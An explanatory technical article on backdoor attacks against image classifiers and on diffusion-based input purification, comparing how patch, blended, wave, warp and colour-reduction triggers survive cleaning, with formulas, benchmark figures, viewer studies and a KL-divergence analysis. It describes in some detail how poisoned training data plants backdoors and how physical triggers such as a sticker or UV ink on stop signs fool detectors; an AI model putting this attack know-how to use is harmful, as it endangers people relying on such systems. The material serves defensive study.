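# Semi-visible and low-visibility backdoor triggers: why cleaning the whole image leaves trigger features behind

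## Backdoors, triggers and the cleaning of inputs

A backdoor attack sabotages a machine-learning model before anyone uses it, most often by adding doctored examples to its training data. The sabotaged model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Triggers for these models range from a small checkerboard in one corner to a faint picture blended into the whole image or a warp too slight for people to notice.

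Unlike defences that change the model, input purification alters images before the model classifies them, so that any trigger they contain no longer works.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) first described the attack, in the setting of outsourced training. A customer who cannot afford to train a network sends its design to a contractor, gets back the trained parameters (the numbers that determine what the network does), and tests the network on held-back images. A dishonest contractor copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies and gives them whatever label suits the attack. The contractor then trains the network as usual on the originals and copies together.

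Training lowers the network's total error over all its examples, so the network learns from the originals to classify correctly and from the stamped copies to give the target label whenever the trigger is present. It can learn both because the trigger distinguishes the two groups of images. Gu and colleagues picture the result as two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a last layer that replaces the classifier's output when the trigger is detected. The contractor cannot add a network to a design that the customer has fixed, so training has to fit both functions into one set of parameters.

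A backdoor attack can work even when every training label is correct. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The network still learns to associate the trigger with that class. SIG, whose trigger is a sinusoidal wave across the image, works this way.

In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel as the trigger, placed in the bottom right corner of handwritten digits, where normal images are always dark. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored network's error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normally trained network's, and sometimes it was lower. On images with the trigger, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. A customer's test images carry no trigger, so accuracy on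 them cannot reveal the backdoor. In a second experiment, the trigger was a yellow square on traffic signs. The backdoored detector's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a normally trained one, and it labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

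They also examined the sign detector's last convolutional layer, the last stage that extracts visual features. Three groups of neurons there were active if and only if the trigger was in the picture, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons. The backdoor neurons are therefore inactive on clean images, which is a good part of why such a model looks normal.

*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoored model f with two conditions. The model gives a clean image x its true label y, so f(x) = y. When the attacker combines the same image with the trigger Δ, the model gives it the target label yₜ, so f(r(x, Δ)) = yₜ. The function r is the method of combining image and trigger, such as pasting, mixing or warping. The poisoned share of the training data can be modest; Li and colleagues poison 10% for most of the attacks they test.

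### A user who cannot open the model

In *BadNets*, the customer receives the model's parameters. Many users today instead send an image to a model on someone else's servers and get back a label, an arrangement called machine learning as a service. The provider may have planted a backdoor deliberately, or may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data from a third party. Users cannot easily tell whether the model has a backdoor, and they have neither the parameters nor the training data to examine.

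Researchers differ on how much access and data they assume such a defender has. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, assume the defender can obtain the model's predictions but cannot access its parameters. Li and colleagues rule out even test queries, because every query costs the user money and takes computing time, but they allow a small clean dataset that resembles the task's images. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, consider it unrealistic to assume such a dataset and instead assume a trustworthy image-tagging model trained elsewhere. Their user also does not know which inputs carry a trigger. Which setting is strictest therefore depends on which restrictions one counts. All of these defenders use some outside knowledge of what normal images look like, and it is hard to see how they could do without it, since a single suspicious image does not come with a clean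 copy for comparison.

This user cannot repair the model, because retraining the network, cutting out neurons and following its gradients all require the parameters. Detection remains possible in some settings, but a detector that discards flagged images leaves the user without an answer, which is a problem when a car has to read a sign. Yang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both give this as their main argument for cleaning the image and keeping it in use.

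A user who does not know which images carry a trigger has to clean all of them, so any damage from cleaning also affects the harmless ones. Cleaning the images also leaves the backdoor in the model. Each new triggered image gives the attacker another chance, and a trigger that cleaning only weakens may still work.

### Counting the results

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to the target class after cleaning, and poisoned-sample accuracy (PA) is the share that it assigns to their true class. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, calls PA robust accuracy. Suppose 1,000 images carry a trigger and none truly belongs to the target class. Without a defence, the model gives nearly all of them the target label. If after cleaning it gives 30 the target label, 850 their true label and 120 some third label, ASR is 3% and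 PA is 85%. The 120 images count towards neither figure. Clean accuracy (CA) is measured on a separate set of images without triggers, which go through the same cleaning. If the model classifies 900 out of 1,000 of them correctly, CA is 90%.

A defender wants both low ASR and high PA, and the first does not guarantee the second. Suppose that, after cleaning, the model assigns only 6 of the 1,000 images to the target class but only 370 to their true class. The trigger no longer works, but the other 624 images are assigned to other wrong classes, so the user still gets a wrong answer most of the time. The cleaning has also destroyed what the model needs to recognise the object.

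Yu and colleagues measured figures close to these when they tested ShrinkPad, a simple defence that shrinks an image and pads it back to its original size, against Blended, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. On small photographs, ASR fell from 100% to 0.56%, but PA was only 36.85%. CA dropped from 87.96% to 59.14%, which confirms that the resizing harms images with no trigger. That harm probably doesn't explain all of the low PA, because the triggered images did considerably worse than the clean ones. The pattern can still obscure the picture underneath when it is too damaged to set off the backdoor.

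High CA can also be misleading. When Yu and colleagues ran SampDetox against Blended on the larger photographs in Imagenette, CA was 85.07%, but ASR was 97.71% and PA was 1.90%. The cleaning had barely changed the images or the trigger. On the smaller photographs in CIFAR-10, the same defence reduced ASR for the same attack to 0.72%, so results on one dataset can't be assumed to hold on another.

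PA values from different papers are not always comparable. Without any defence, Yang and colleagues report a PA of 10.18% and an ASR of 99.97% for the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, which add up to more than 100%. Their PA probably includes images whose true label is the target label, about a tenth of the dataset, which the model classifies correctly because of the trigger. Their ASR evidently excludes these images, since it falls to about 2% after a successful cleaning, which it could not do if they were counted. For the same attack, Li and colleagues report a PA of 4.66% and an ASR of 95.03%, which add up to less than 100%. A PA of 10% on CIFAR-10 can therefore mean that a defence failed completely in one paper and that it recovered a little accuracy in another.

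Four datasets recur in the experiments. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a model with no backdoor and no cleaning. Yang and colleagues measured it for the first three datasets, and Yu and colleagues for Imagenette.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Image size in pixels | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32 | 93.84% |
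| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 32 × 32 in Yu and colleagues' tests | 98.12% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Reduced photographs of many kinds of object | 200 | 64 × 64 | 56.71% |
| Imagenette | Photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes | 10 | 160 × 160 or 256 × 256 | 86.70% |

The accuracy column shows how well the model does on unmodified images, which sets a rough ceiling on PA. A PA of 51% is close to that ceiling on Tiny-ImageNet but would be very poor on traffic signs.

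### Adding noise and removing it

Adding random noise to an image often breaks the trigger, but it also damages the rest of the picture. Some defences then denoise the image in the hope of restoring only the picture. Yang and colleagues tested a version of their defence that only adds noise to CIFAR-10 images. Against Blended, it left an ASR of 1.53% and a PA of 45.22%. The full defence, which also removes the noise, left almost the same ASR (1.96%) and raised PA to 86.65%. Li and colleagues found a larger difference in PA when they left the denoising out of their own method. Against BadNets, this version had an ASR of 0.17% and a PA of only 29.93%, compared with a PA of 84.73% for the complete method.

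The tool for this is a diffusion model, more exactly a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), a network that removes Gaussian noise from images in small steps. It comes with a recipe for adding the noise in the first place, the forward step:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z

Here x₀ is the image as it arrives, including any trigger, and xₜ is the same image after t steps of noise. The noise z has the same size as the image, and each of its values is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number ᾱₜ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions of image and noise in the mixture. A fixed schedule of numbers β₁, β₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1, sets how much noise each step adds. With αₜ = 1 − βₜ, ᾱₜ is the product of α₁ through αₜ.

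Each step multiplies the previous image by √αₜ and adds fresh noise multiplied by √βₜ. The steps combine into one formula because the sum of independent Gaussian noises is also Gaussian. After step t, the noise has variance αₜ(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) + βₜ, which equals 1 − ᾱₜ. If ᾱₜ is 0.99, the image keeps a weight of about 0.995 and the noise gets a weight of 0.1. As t grows, ᾱₜ shrinks towards 0 until almost only noise remains. The diffusion model of Yang and colleagues has 1,000 steps, of which they use 20 for the light noise that covers the whole image.

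The way back relies on a trained network, θ. During training θ receives ordinary images with known noise added and learns to estimate that noise from xₜ and t. To clean an image, the defender applies the reverse step, beginning at the chosen t and counting down to 1:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · θ(xₜ, t)) + σₜ · z

Each round subtracts part of the estimated noise, rescales the image to undo the shrinking by √αₜ, and adds a little fresh noise z with standard deviation σₜ, where σₜ² = βₜ(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁)/(1 − ᾱₜ). The last round adds no fresh noise. Since θ(xₜ, t) is an estimate, the final image is a plausible reconstruction and will differ somewhat from x₀ even where there was no trigger.

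The quality of the reconstruction depends on the images θ was trained on. In a test on face photographs, Yang and colleagues obtained a CA of 92.06% against the BadNets attack with a diffusion model trained on faces, but only 55.47% with one trained on ImageNet's general photographs. ASR stayed below 2% in both cases, so the ImageNet model also disrupted the trigger, but it degraded the faces in the process.

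A global pass, which Yang and colleagues call global detoxification, cleans the whole image before the user sends it to the model. It adds the same light noise across the image and then runs the reverse steps. The user doesn't have to guess whether there is a trigger or where it is, but the noise must be light enough to preserve the picture, so a faint pattern spread over the whole image may also remain. What is left of the trigger after a global pass, and when is it enough to activate the backdoor?

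## Measurements: trigger families and how visible they are

How much of a trigger remains after cleaning the whole image depends partly on how the attacker put it there. Some attacks overwrite a few pixels completely, others change every pixel a little, and some add no picture but only shift or round the existing values. Researchers have also tried to measure how visible each kind is, since a faint trigger might seem easy to destroy with faint noise. They have used an image-similarity score and asked people to pick out the altered images, and the results do not always agree.

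In the formulas below, x is the clean image and x′ is the same image with the trigger. Each pixel has a value from 0 (darkest) to 255 in each colour channel.

### Patches that replace pixels

Li and colleagues write the BadNets patch as

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + Δ ⊙ m

where Δ is the trigger pattern, ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, and the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Nothing of the original picture remains inside the patch, and nothing changes outside it. Yang and colleagues use a 3 × 3 black-and-white checkerboard in the lower right corner, which covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

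Several other attacks work on the same principle. Label Consistent (LC), a clean-label attack, uses four such checkerboards in Li and colleagues' tests. TrojanNN optimises its pattern, an apple shape in these tests, to activate chosen neurons as strongly as possible. The input-aware attack, which Yang and colleagues call Dynamic, trains a second network to make a different pattern for each image, and each pattern works only on its own image. The attack's changes are usually small and local, according to *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), but they can affect the whole image, so it is less clearly a patch attack than BadNets.

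### Patterns mixed into the whole image

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, looked for triggers that people would find hard to notice in training data. They added about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000, and the resulting backdoor had an ASR above 90%. A network can evidently learn an inconspicuous pattern from very few examples. Their Blended attack mixes the image with a pattern k of the same size:

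x′ = (1 − a) · x + a · k

The blend ratio a sets how strongly the pattern shows through. Li and colleagues use a picture of Hello Kitty with a = 0.2.

If a pixel has the value 200 where the pattern has the value 50, blending changes it to 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170, a drop of 30. The change always equals a(k − x), so a pixel that already matches the pattern stays the same, and no pixel changes by more than 0.2 × 255 = 51 levels. A neighbouring pixel with the value 100, under the same pattern value of 50, becomes 90, so the difference between the two pixels shrinks from 100 to 80. Blending therefore adds a faint copy of the pattern and also removes a fifth of the picture's contrast. The added part, a · k, is identical in every triggered image, which gives the network something constant to learn. The pattern need not be a recognisable picture. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored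 Deep Models* (2021) uses the same blend ratio with a pattern of random pixel values.

A mask can also limit where the pattern goes, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains. One way to write this is

x′ = (1 − a·m) ⊙ x + a·m ⊙ k

With a = 1 and a small mask, this is the BadNets patch. With a = 0.2 and a mask that covers everything, it is Blended. An attacker can choose the area and the transparency separately, so a trigger may be both small and see-through. The *Overview* gives the example of black-framed glasses blended onto a face at a ratio of 0.2.

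SIG adds a wave to the image. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, define it for the pixel in row i and column j as

x′(i, j) = x(i, j) + D · sin(2πjf/w)

where D is the strength, w is the number of columns and f is the number of full waves across the image. The added value depends only on the column, so the wave appears as vertical stripes. For traffic signs 32 pixels wide, Barni and colleagues set D = 20 and f = 6. Column 4 then becomes 20 levels darker, column 12 becomes 20 levels brighter and column 8 does not change. They call the result almost, but not perfectly, invisible. Yang and colleagues use broader stripes, with f = 3.

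For handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues instead used a ramp that gradually brightens the dark background from left to right. On traffic signs, the ramp was too hard for the network to detect among the textures, so whether a network can detect a trigger depends on the images as well as the trigger itself.

The Low Frequency (LF) attack also uses a smooth pattern. Many triggers cause abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, known as high-frequency artefacts, and a detector can use these to find the trigger. LF filters them out. Its pattern comes from an optimisation and has no simple formula. According to *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), the attacker generates it using both the training set and a pre-trained model.

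Faint overlays also occur in the physical world. When a photograph is taken through a window, the camera can record a faint reflection of a second scene mixed with the first, much like the mixture Blended produces digitally. The ReFool attack, which *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) includes in its comparisons, disguises its trigger as this kind of reflection.

### Changes that add no picture

WaNet, Nguyen and Tran's own attack, bends the image slightly:

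x′ = W(x, M)

For each pixel of the new image, the warping field M specifies the point in the old image that supplies its value. To make M, the attacker gives each point of a coarse 4 × 4 grid a small random offset, extends these offsets smoothly to all pixels, and keeps every point inside the image border. Most points fall between pixels, so the function W takes a weighted average of the nearest pixels. If a point lies a quarter of the way from a pixel with value 100 to one with value 140, the new value is 110. Warping changes nothing where neighbouring pixels are equal, so its effect is concentrated at edges and textures.

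At first the networks reached a high ASR by learning small pixel-level artefacts that the warping left behind, rather than the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore added training images with other random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp set off the backdoor.

BPP, which Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, introduced, reduces the number of colours. An ordinary image stores each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. BPP rounds the values to d bits:

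x′ = 255 · round(x · (2ᵈ − 1)/255) / (2ᵈ − 1)

The default, d = 5, leaves 32 levels. A value of 100 becomes 12.16 on the coarser scale, which rounds to 12 and converts back to about 99. Rounding changes no value by more than about 4 on the original scale. Dithering then passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, which hides the bands that a small palette would otherwise leave in smooth areas. Models trained in the ordinary way had trouble learning such small changes, so Wang and colleagues developed a special training method for the attack.

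ISSBA uses steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. A trained network encodes a text string into each image as faint noise that differs from image to image. WaveAttack generates its trigger with a discrete wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and layers of finer detail.

### Visibility as a similarity score

Yang and colleagues measure visibility with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small blocks at the same position in two images. For a block of the clean image (1) and the matching block of the triggered image (2), the standard definition is

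SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

Here μ is a block's mean brightness, σ² is its variance and σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two blocks. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. The average over all blocks is the SSIM of the two images, which ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when they are identical. Yang and colleagues convert it into a visibility score,

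v = (1 − SSIM)/2

so that an unchanged image scores 0 and higher scores mean more visible triggers.

They also measure how well a triggered image withstands noise. They mix it with Gaussian noise ε,

xₘ = (1 − η) · x′ + η · ε

and take the noise share η needed to change the model's prediction as the image's robustness.

Yang and colleagues computed visibility (v) and robustness (η) for ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using 200 randomly chosen images per attack. Images with v below 0.13 had η below 0.18, and images with η of 0.18 or more had highly visible triggers. Yang and colleagues present these as two observations, but each follows from the other. These results do not imply that every highly visible trigger is robust. They do support SampDetox's plan to use light noise everywhere against faint triggers and strong noise in particular places against visible ones.

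The scores do not match Yang and colleagues' labels. They call BadNets, SIG, LC, TrojanNN and Dynamic visible and the other five attacks invisible, but only SIG (0.185) and TrojanNN (0.137) have an average v above 0.13. BadNets averages 0.052, lower than the "invisible" Blended at 0.067, even though the BadNets checkerboard in the corner of the image is easy to see.

The averaging explains much of this. A patch affects only the blocks that overlap it, and all the others have an SSIM of 1. An overlay affects blocks everywhere, but the kind of change it makes lowers SSIM only slightly. Suppose a block has a mean brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, and the overlay has a uniform value of 240 across it. At a blend ratio of 0.2, the mean rises to 144 and the standard deviation falls to 16. With the usual constants (c₁ ≈ 6.5 and c₂ ≈ 58.5), the block's SSIM is about 0.96 and its v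 is only 0.02, even though it is now 24 levels brighter.

SSIM is much more sensitive to stripes on a plain background. If a block of clear sky has a standard deviation of 2, adding a wave of strength 20 contributes a variance of about 200 that is unrelated to the picture, and the block's SSIM falls to about 0.25. This is probably why SIG has the highest score of all ten attacks, even though a wave of that strength changes each pixel less than Blended can.

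### Sorting triggers by their effect on the area they cover

Li and colleagues reject SSIM for sorting triggers, with BadNets as their main example. The BadNets patch barely lowers the image's overall similarity to the original, but it completely covers the pixels underneath, and removing it takes strong noise in that spot. They argue that a defence that sorts triggers by overall similarity may apply too little noise there and leave enough of the patch to activate the backdoor.

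Li and colleagues classify triggers by what they do to the area they cover. A high-visibility trigger replaces the pixels there, creating a region that does not belong to the picture. A semi-visible trigger is a pattern mixed faintly into every pixel of the image. A low-visibility trigger changes the image almost imperceptibly, and Li and colleagues expect light noise to destroy it. The table lists their classes alongside Yang and colleagues' names and average scores.

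| Attack | Change to the image | Average v | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Checkerboard in one corner | 0.052 | Visible | High-visibility |
| LC | Small checkerboards | 0.121 | Visible | High-visibility |
| TrojanNN | Apple-shaped pattern | 0.137 | Visible | High-visibility |
| Dynamic (input-aware) | Different pattern for each image | 0.098 | Visible | High-visibility |
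| SIG | Wave across the image | 0.185 | Visible | Semi-visible |
| Blended | Faint picture over the image | 0.067 | Invisible | Semi-visible |
| LF | Smooth optimised pattern | 0.005 | Invisible | Semi-visible |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 0.005 | Invisible | Low-visibility |
| ISSBA | Hidden text as faint noise | 0.006 | Invisible | Low-visibility |
| BPP | Fewer colours, with dithering | 0.009 | Invisible | Low-visibility |
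| WaveAttack | Wavelet-based change | Not measured | Not in the study | Low-visibility |

The disagreement is only about SIG, Blended and LF. Yang and colleagues group Blended and LF with WaNet and expect light noise to be enough, but they treat SIG as a visible trigger that their method can locate and remove. Li and colleagues think all three need the same special treatment, because each trigger is mixed into the whole image and there is no separate region to cut out.

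LF does not fit the three-way scheme well. Li and colleagues class it as semi-visible because of how it combines with the picture, but the name is somewhat misleading because LF changes the image very little and has the same score as WaNet. They define their classes in words, without a score or a cut-off, so classifying borderline triggers is a matter of judgement. The see-through glasses, for example, cover a limited area like a patch but leave the face partly visible underneath.

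Even so, their scheme seems more useful for choosing a defence, because cutting out a region and filling it in can work on a patch, whatever its SSIM, but not on an overlay that covers the whole image.

### What people notice

Nguyen and Tran tested how well people can spot the triggers. They took 25 random traffic signs from GTSRB, made a triggered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people first learned how the attack worked and what to look for, then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers for each attack. Wang and colleagues later repeated the test and added BPP.

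The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. "Missed" means that a participant mistook a triggered sign for a genuine one, and "false alarm" means the reverse. Someone guessing would be wrong about half the time.

| Attack | Missed, Nguyen and Tran | False alarm, Nguyen and Tran | Missed, Wang and colleagues | False alarm, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
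| Blended | 1.4% | 10.1% | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| ReFool (reflection) | 2.3% | 13.1% | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 42.0% | 21.8% |
| BPP | Not tested | Not tested | 50.7% | 48.1% |

In both tests, people missed Blended less often than the patch. The 1.4% in the first test is 14 wrong answers out of 1,000. Participants also raised more false alarms for Blended, so they may have missed fewer partly because they were more inclined to suspect any sign. Overall error rates, which count both misses and false alarms, were close (5.7% for Blended and 7.4% for the patch in the first test, 4.7% and 5.0% in the second). Blended is clearly not invisible to people who know what to look for.

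WaNet was much harder to spot, though not impossible. The traffic signs that most often gave it away included a round sign that was not quite round and another with a slightly curved edge. People did no better than guessing at spotting BPP.

Participants in both tests were looking for a trigger they had learned about, so someone casually checking a dataset would probably miss more. Each test used only 25 signs, and many of the answers came from the same person, so the 2,000 answers carry less information than 2,000 independent ones. In each test, the researchers' own attack came out best. Neither test included LF, the trigger for which a viewer test would be most useful in comparing the two classifications.

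The SSIM scores and the viewer tests match at the extremes. SIG has the highest v and the fewest wrong answers overall, while WaNet and BPP have very low scores and fooled people most. The two measures differ on finer distinctions, since BPP has a slightly higher v than WaNet but was harder for people to detect. The comparison is rough because the scores come from small photographs and the viewer tests from traffic signs. Yang and colleagues chose SSIM because it matches human vision better than pixel-by-pixel error, which is compatible with Wang and colleagues' claim that SSIM does not match human vision well.

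A trigger on a real object has to stay unnoticed for longer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FRBAT*, point out that a sticker on a road sign is there before the victim's car arrives, so somebody may see it and remove it. They make the same objection to traffic cones, reflective tape and mud on the road. Their evidence is a set of pictures comparing eight physical triggers. The argument is plausible, but they neither asked viewers to find the triggers nor counted how often people remove them.

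Their own trigger is a patch of fluorescent ink that is transparent until lit by an ultraviolet lamp. In a one-minute video, the model read the sign correctly while the ink was invisible and misread it when the lamp was on. The attack worked much better at night than by day, because the ink has to glow brightly enough for the camera. A trigger's visibility can depend on when someone looks, since this pattern is plain to see during the attack but a person who inspected the sign beforehand would have found nothing.

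### Visibility and survival under noise

A larger change to an image usually takes more noise to hide, so visibility helps somewhat to predict which triggers noise will destroy. SIG is conspicuous both by SSIM and to viewers, and Yang et al. and Li et al. agree that a global pass does not remove it. The low scores are harder to interpret. LF and WaNet both average 0.005, but LF is a smooth pattern across the image and WaNet mostly changes the edges, so noise that varies from pixel to pixel may affect them differently.

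SSIM and viewer tests also don't measure how the model responds to an image. Nguyen and Tran's first networks responded to pixel-level artefacts and their later ones to the warp itself, but a given warped image has the same SSIM and looks the same to a person whichever network receives it. A little noise could plausibly stop the artefacts from triggering the first networks while the warp still triggered the later ones, though Nguyen and Tran did not test this.

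Yang and colleagues' robustness measure is a better guide because it includes the model. But it only adds noise, whereas a global pass both adds and removes noise. It also counts any change of prediction, even to another wrong class, so a low η doesn't guarantee a high PA.

A trigger that is fragile under noise can still survive other distortions. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and 96% of the photographs still set off the backdoor. The photographs were visibly worse in quality, but a camera largely preserves shapes, and the warp changes shapes.

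An attacker can also use a faint trigger in training, to keep the poisoned images inconspicuous, and a stronger one in the attack. Barni and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a faint ramp of strength 30 on 30% of the images of the digit 7, their target class. When they added the same ramp to other digits, ASR was 49%, and it rose to 61% at strength 40, 77% at 60 and 87% at 80. A defence that halved the ramp from 60 to 30 would still have left this attack working about half the time.

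## Theory: what noising and denoising can remove

Adding noise makes a triggered image and its clean original harder to tell apart. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this and use it to justify the global pass. Their proof holds for every trigger, so it can't explain why some survive and others don't. A better explanation is based on the difference between coarse and fine image detail, though parts of it remain untested.

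### A distance that shrinks with every step

Take a clean image x and its triggered version x′, and add t steps of noise to each. Because the noise is random, each image can turn into many different noisy ones. These form two probability distributions, Pₜ for the clean image and Qₜ for the triggered one. Yang and colleagues measure the distance between them with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(Pₜ/Qₜ) over noisy images from Pₜ. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Their Theorem 4.1 states that

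KL(Pₜ₊₁ ‖ Qₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ)

so the distance falls with every step of noise, unless the two distributions were identical to begin with.

The proof starts with a single pixel value. After t steps, the clean value has a normal distribution with mean μ₁ = √ᾱₜ · x, and the triggered value has one with mean μ₂ = √ᾱₜ · x′. Both have the same variance, σ² = 1 − ᾱₜ. For a noisy value s, the log of the ratio of the two densities is

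((s − μ₂)² − (s − μ₁)²) / (2σ²)

On average over Pₜ, (s − μ₁)² equals σ² and (s − μ₂)² equals σ² + (μ₁ − μ₂)². The σ² terms cancel and leave (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). The noise in one value is independent of the noise in the others, so the contributions of all values simply add up:

KL = ½ · ᾱₜ · ‖x − x′‖² / (1 − ᾱₜ)

Here ‖x − x′‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two images over all pixels and colour channels. The fraction ᾱₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ) equals 1/(1 − ᾱₜ) − 1, which falls whenever ᾱₜ falls. Each noising step multiplies ᾱₜ by a number below 1, so the fraction and the KL both fall.

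Yang and colleagues add that the KL eventually falls below any threshold, however small, which is true if the schedule runs until ᾱₜ is practically 0. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the KL to be small by step 20, where the global pass stops. It may have fallen by then and still be very large.

### How large the distance is after 20 steps

Yang and colleagues do not report the KL for any trigger, but their settings are enough to calculate it roughly. The numbers in this part come from worked examples with assumed triggers, not from experiments.

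Their diffusion model uses a "cosine" schedule of 1,000 steps. In its standard form,

ᾱₜ = f(t)/f(0), with f(t) = cos²((t/1000 + 0.008)/1.008 · π/2)

where 0.008 is the usual offset. At step 20, ᾱₜ is about 0.9983. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, so one unit is 127.5 grey levels, and the noise has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9983) · 127.5, or about 5 levels. At step 120, the heaviest noise that SampDetox applies to suspicious regions in its second stage, ᾱₜ is about 0.961 and the noise is about 25 levels.

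A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Suppose an attacker blends in a pattern at a ratio of 0.2, and the root-mean-square (RMS) difference between image and pattern is 0.7 on the −1 to 1 scale. The trigger then makes an RMS change of 0.14, or about 18 levels, so ‖x − x′‖² is 3,072 × 0.14², or about 60. The KL is about 17,000 at step 20 and 740 at step 120.

The table adds three other triggers. The wave has a strength of 20, as in Barni and colleagues' tests on traffic signs. The figure for the warp is an assumption, and the figure for colour reduction comes from rounding to 32 levels without dithering.

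| Trigger | RMS change in grey levels | KL at step 20 | KL at step 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended, ratio 0.2 | 18 | 17,000 | 740 |
| Sinusoidal wave, strength 20 | 14 | 11,000 | 460 |
| Slight warp | 5 (assumed) | 1,300 | 58 |
| Rounding to 32 levels | 2.4 | 300 | 13 |

At a KL of 740, an ideal detector that has both x and x′ and must decide which of them a noisy image came from would practically never be wrong. The blended trigger changes a typical value by less than the noise does at step 120, so a single value is weak evidence and contributes only about 0.24 to the KL, but the detector can combine all 3,072 values. For the detector to be wrong 5% of the time, the KL would have to fall to about 5.4, which takes about 743 steps. By then the noisy image contains 39% of the original signal and more than twice as much noise as signal.

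Pinsker's inequality implies that any classifier's probability of outputting the target label can differ between the two noisy images by at most √(KL/2). To guarantee a difference of at most 10 percentage points with this bound, the KL must be at most 0.02, which the blended trigger reaches only around step 983 of 1,000.

This guarantee still holds after denoising, because applying the same process to both images cannot increase the KL between them. A small KL would therefore prove that the trigger no longer works after cleaning. If the KL is large, the trigger may or may not still work, because the denoiser could discard it or the model could fail to respond to what is left.

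### Why the formula does not separate the trigger families

Yang et al. and Li et al. both find that light noise defeats warping and colour-reduction triggers. Yet in the examples above, an ideal detector would still recognise either trigger almost always after 20 steps. The assumed warp has a higher KL at step 20 than the blended pattern has at step 120. KL rises with trigger strength, but no obvious cut-off separates the triggers that survive from those that don't.

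A more basic problem, which doesn't depend on assumed strengths, is that the formula uses only the sum of squared differences. If an attacker shuffled the pixels of the smooth sinusoidal wave into random speckle, the KL would stay the same. But a denoiser would almost certainly treat the two very differently, since only the speckle looks like noise.

The backdoored model is also far from an ideal detector. It has no clean copy for comparison, and its training does not usually teach it to find the trigger under noise. Yang and colleagues tried adding noise to the training samples to make WaNet, the warping attack, more robust. With a noise share of 0.2, ASR without any defence fell from 91.05% to 52.53%. With a share of 0.3 it fell to 1.36%, so the network had hardly learned the backdoor, although BadNets still had an ASR of 82.12% at that share. A real network may therefore be unable to use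 evidence that an ideal detector could use, particularly when that evidence consists of many tiny changes.

### The original argument was about adversarial perturbations

The idea for this kind of theorem comes from work on a different attack, the adversarial perturbation. This is a small change that an attacker calculates for a particular image to make a model with no backdoor misclassify it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a global pass to remove such perturbations.

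Their theorem concerns whole populations of images. If p is the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of attacked ones, the KL between them falls as noise accumulates. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) gives the rate of the fall:

dKL/dt = −½ · g(t)² · D_F

where g(t) sets how fast noise enters and D_F, the Fisher divergence, measures the average squared gap between the slopes of the two log densities. Yang and colleagues' closed form obeys the same equation. For two normal distributions with equal variance, D_F is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/σ⁴, summed over all values, and differentiating the closed form gives exactly this rate. The slopes become more alike as the noise grows, so on a steady noise schedule each further step removes less of the distance than the one before.

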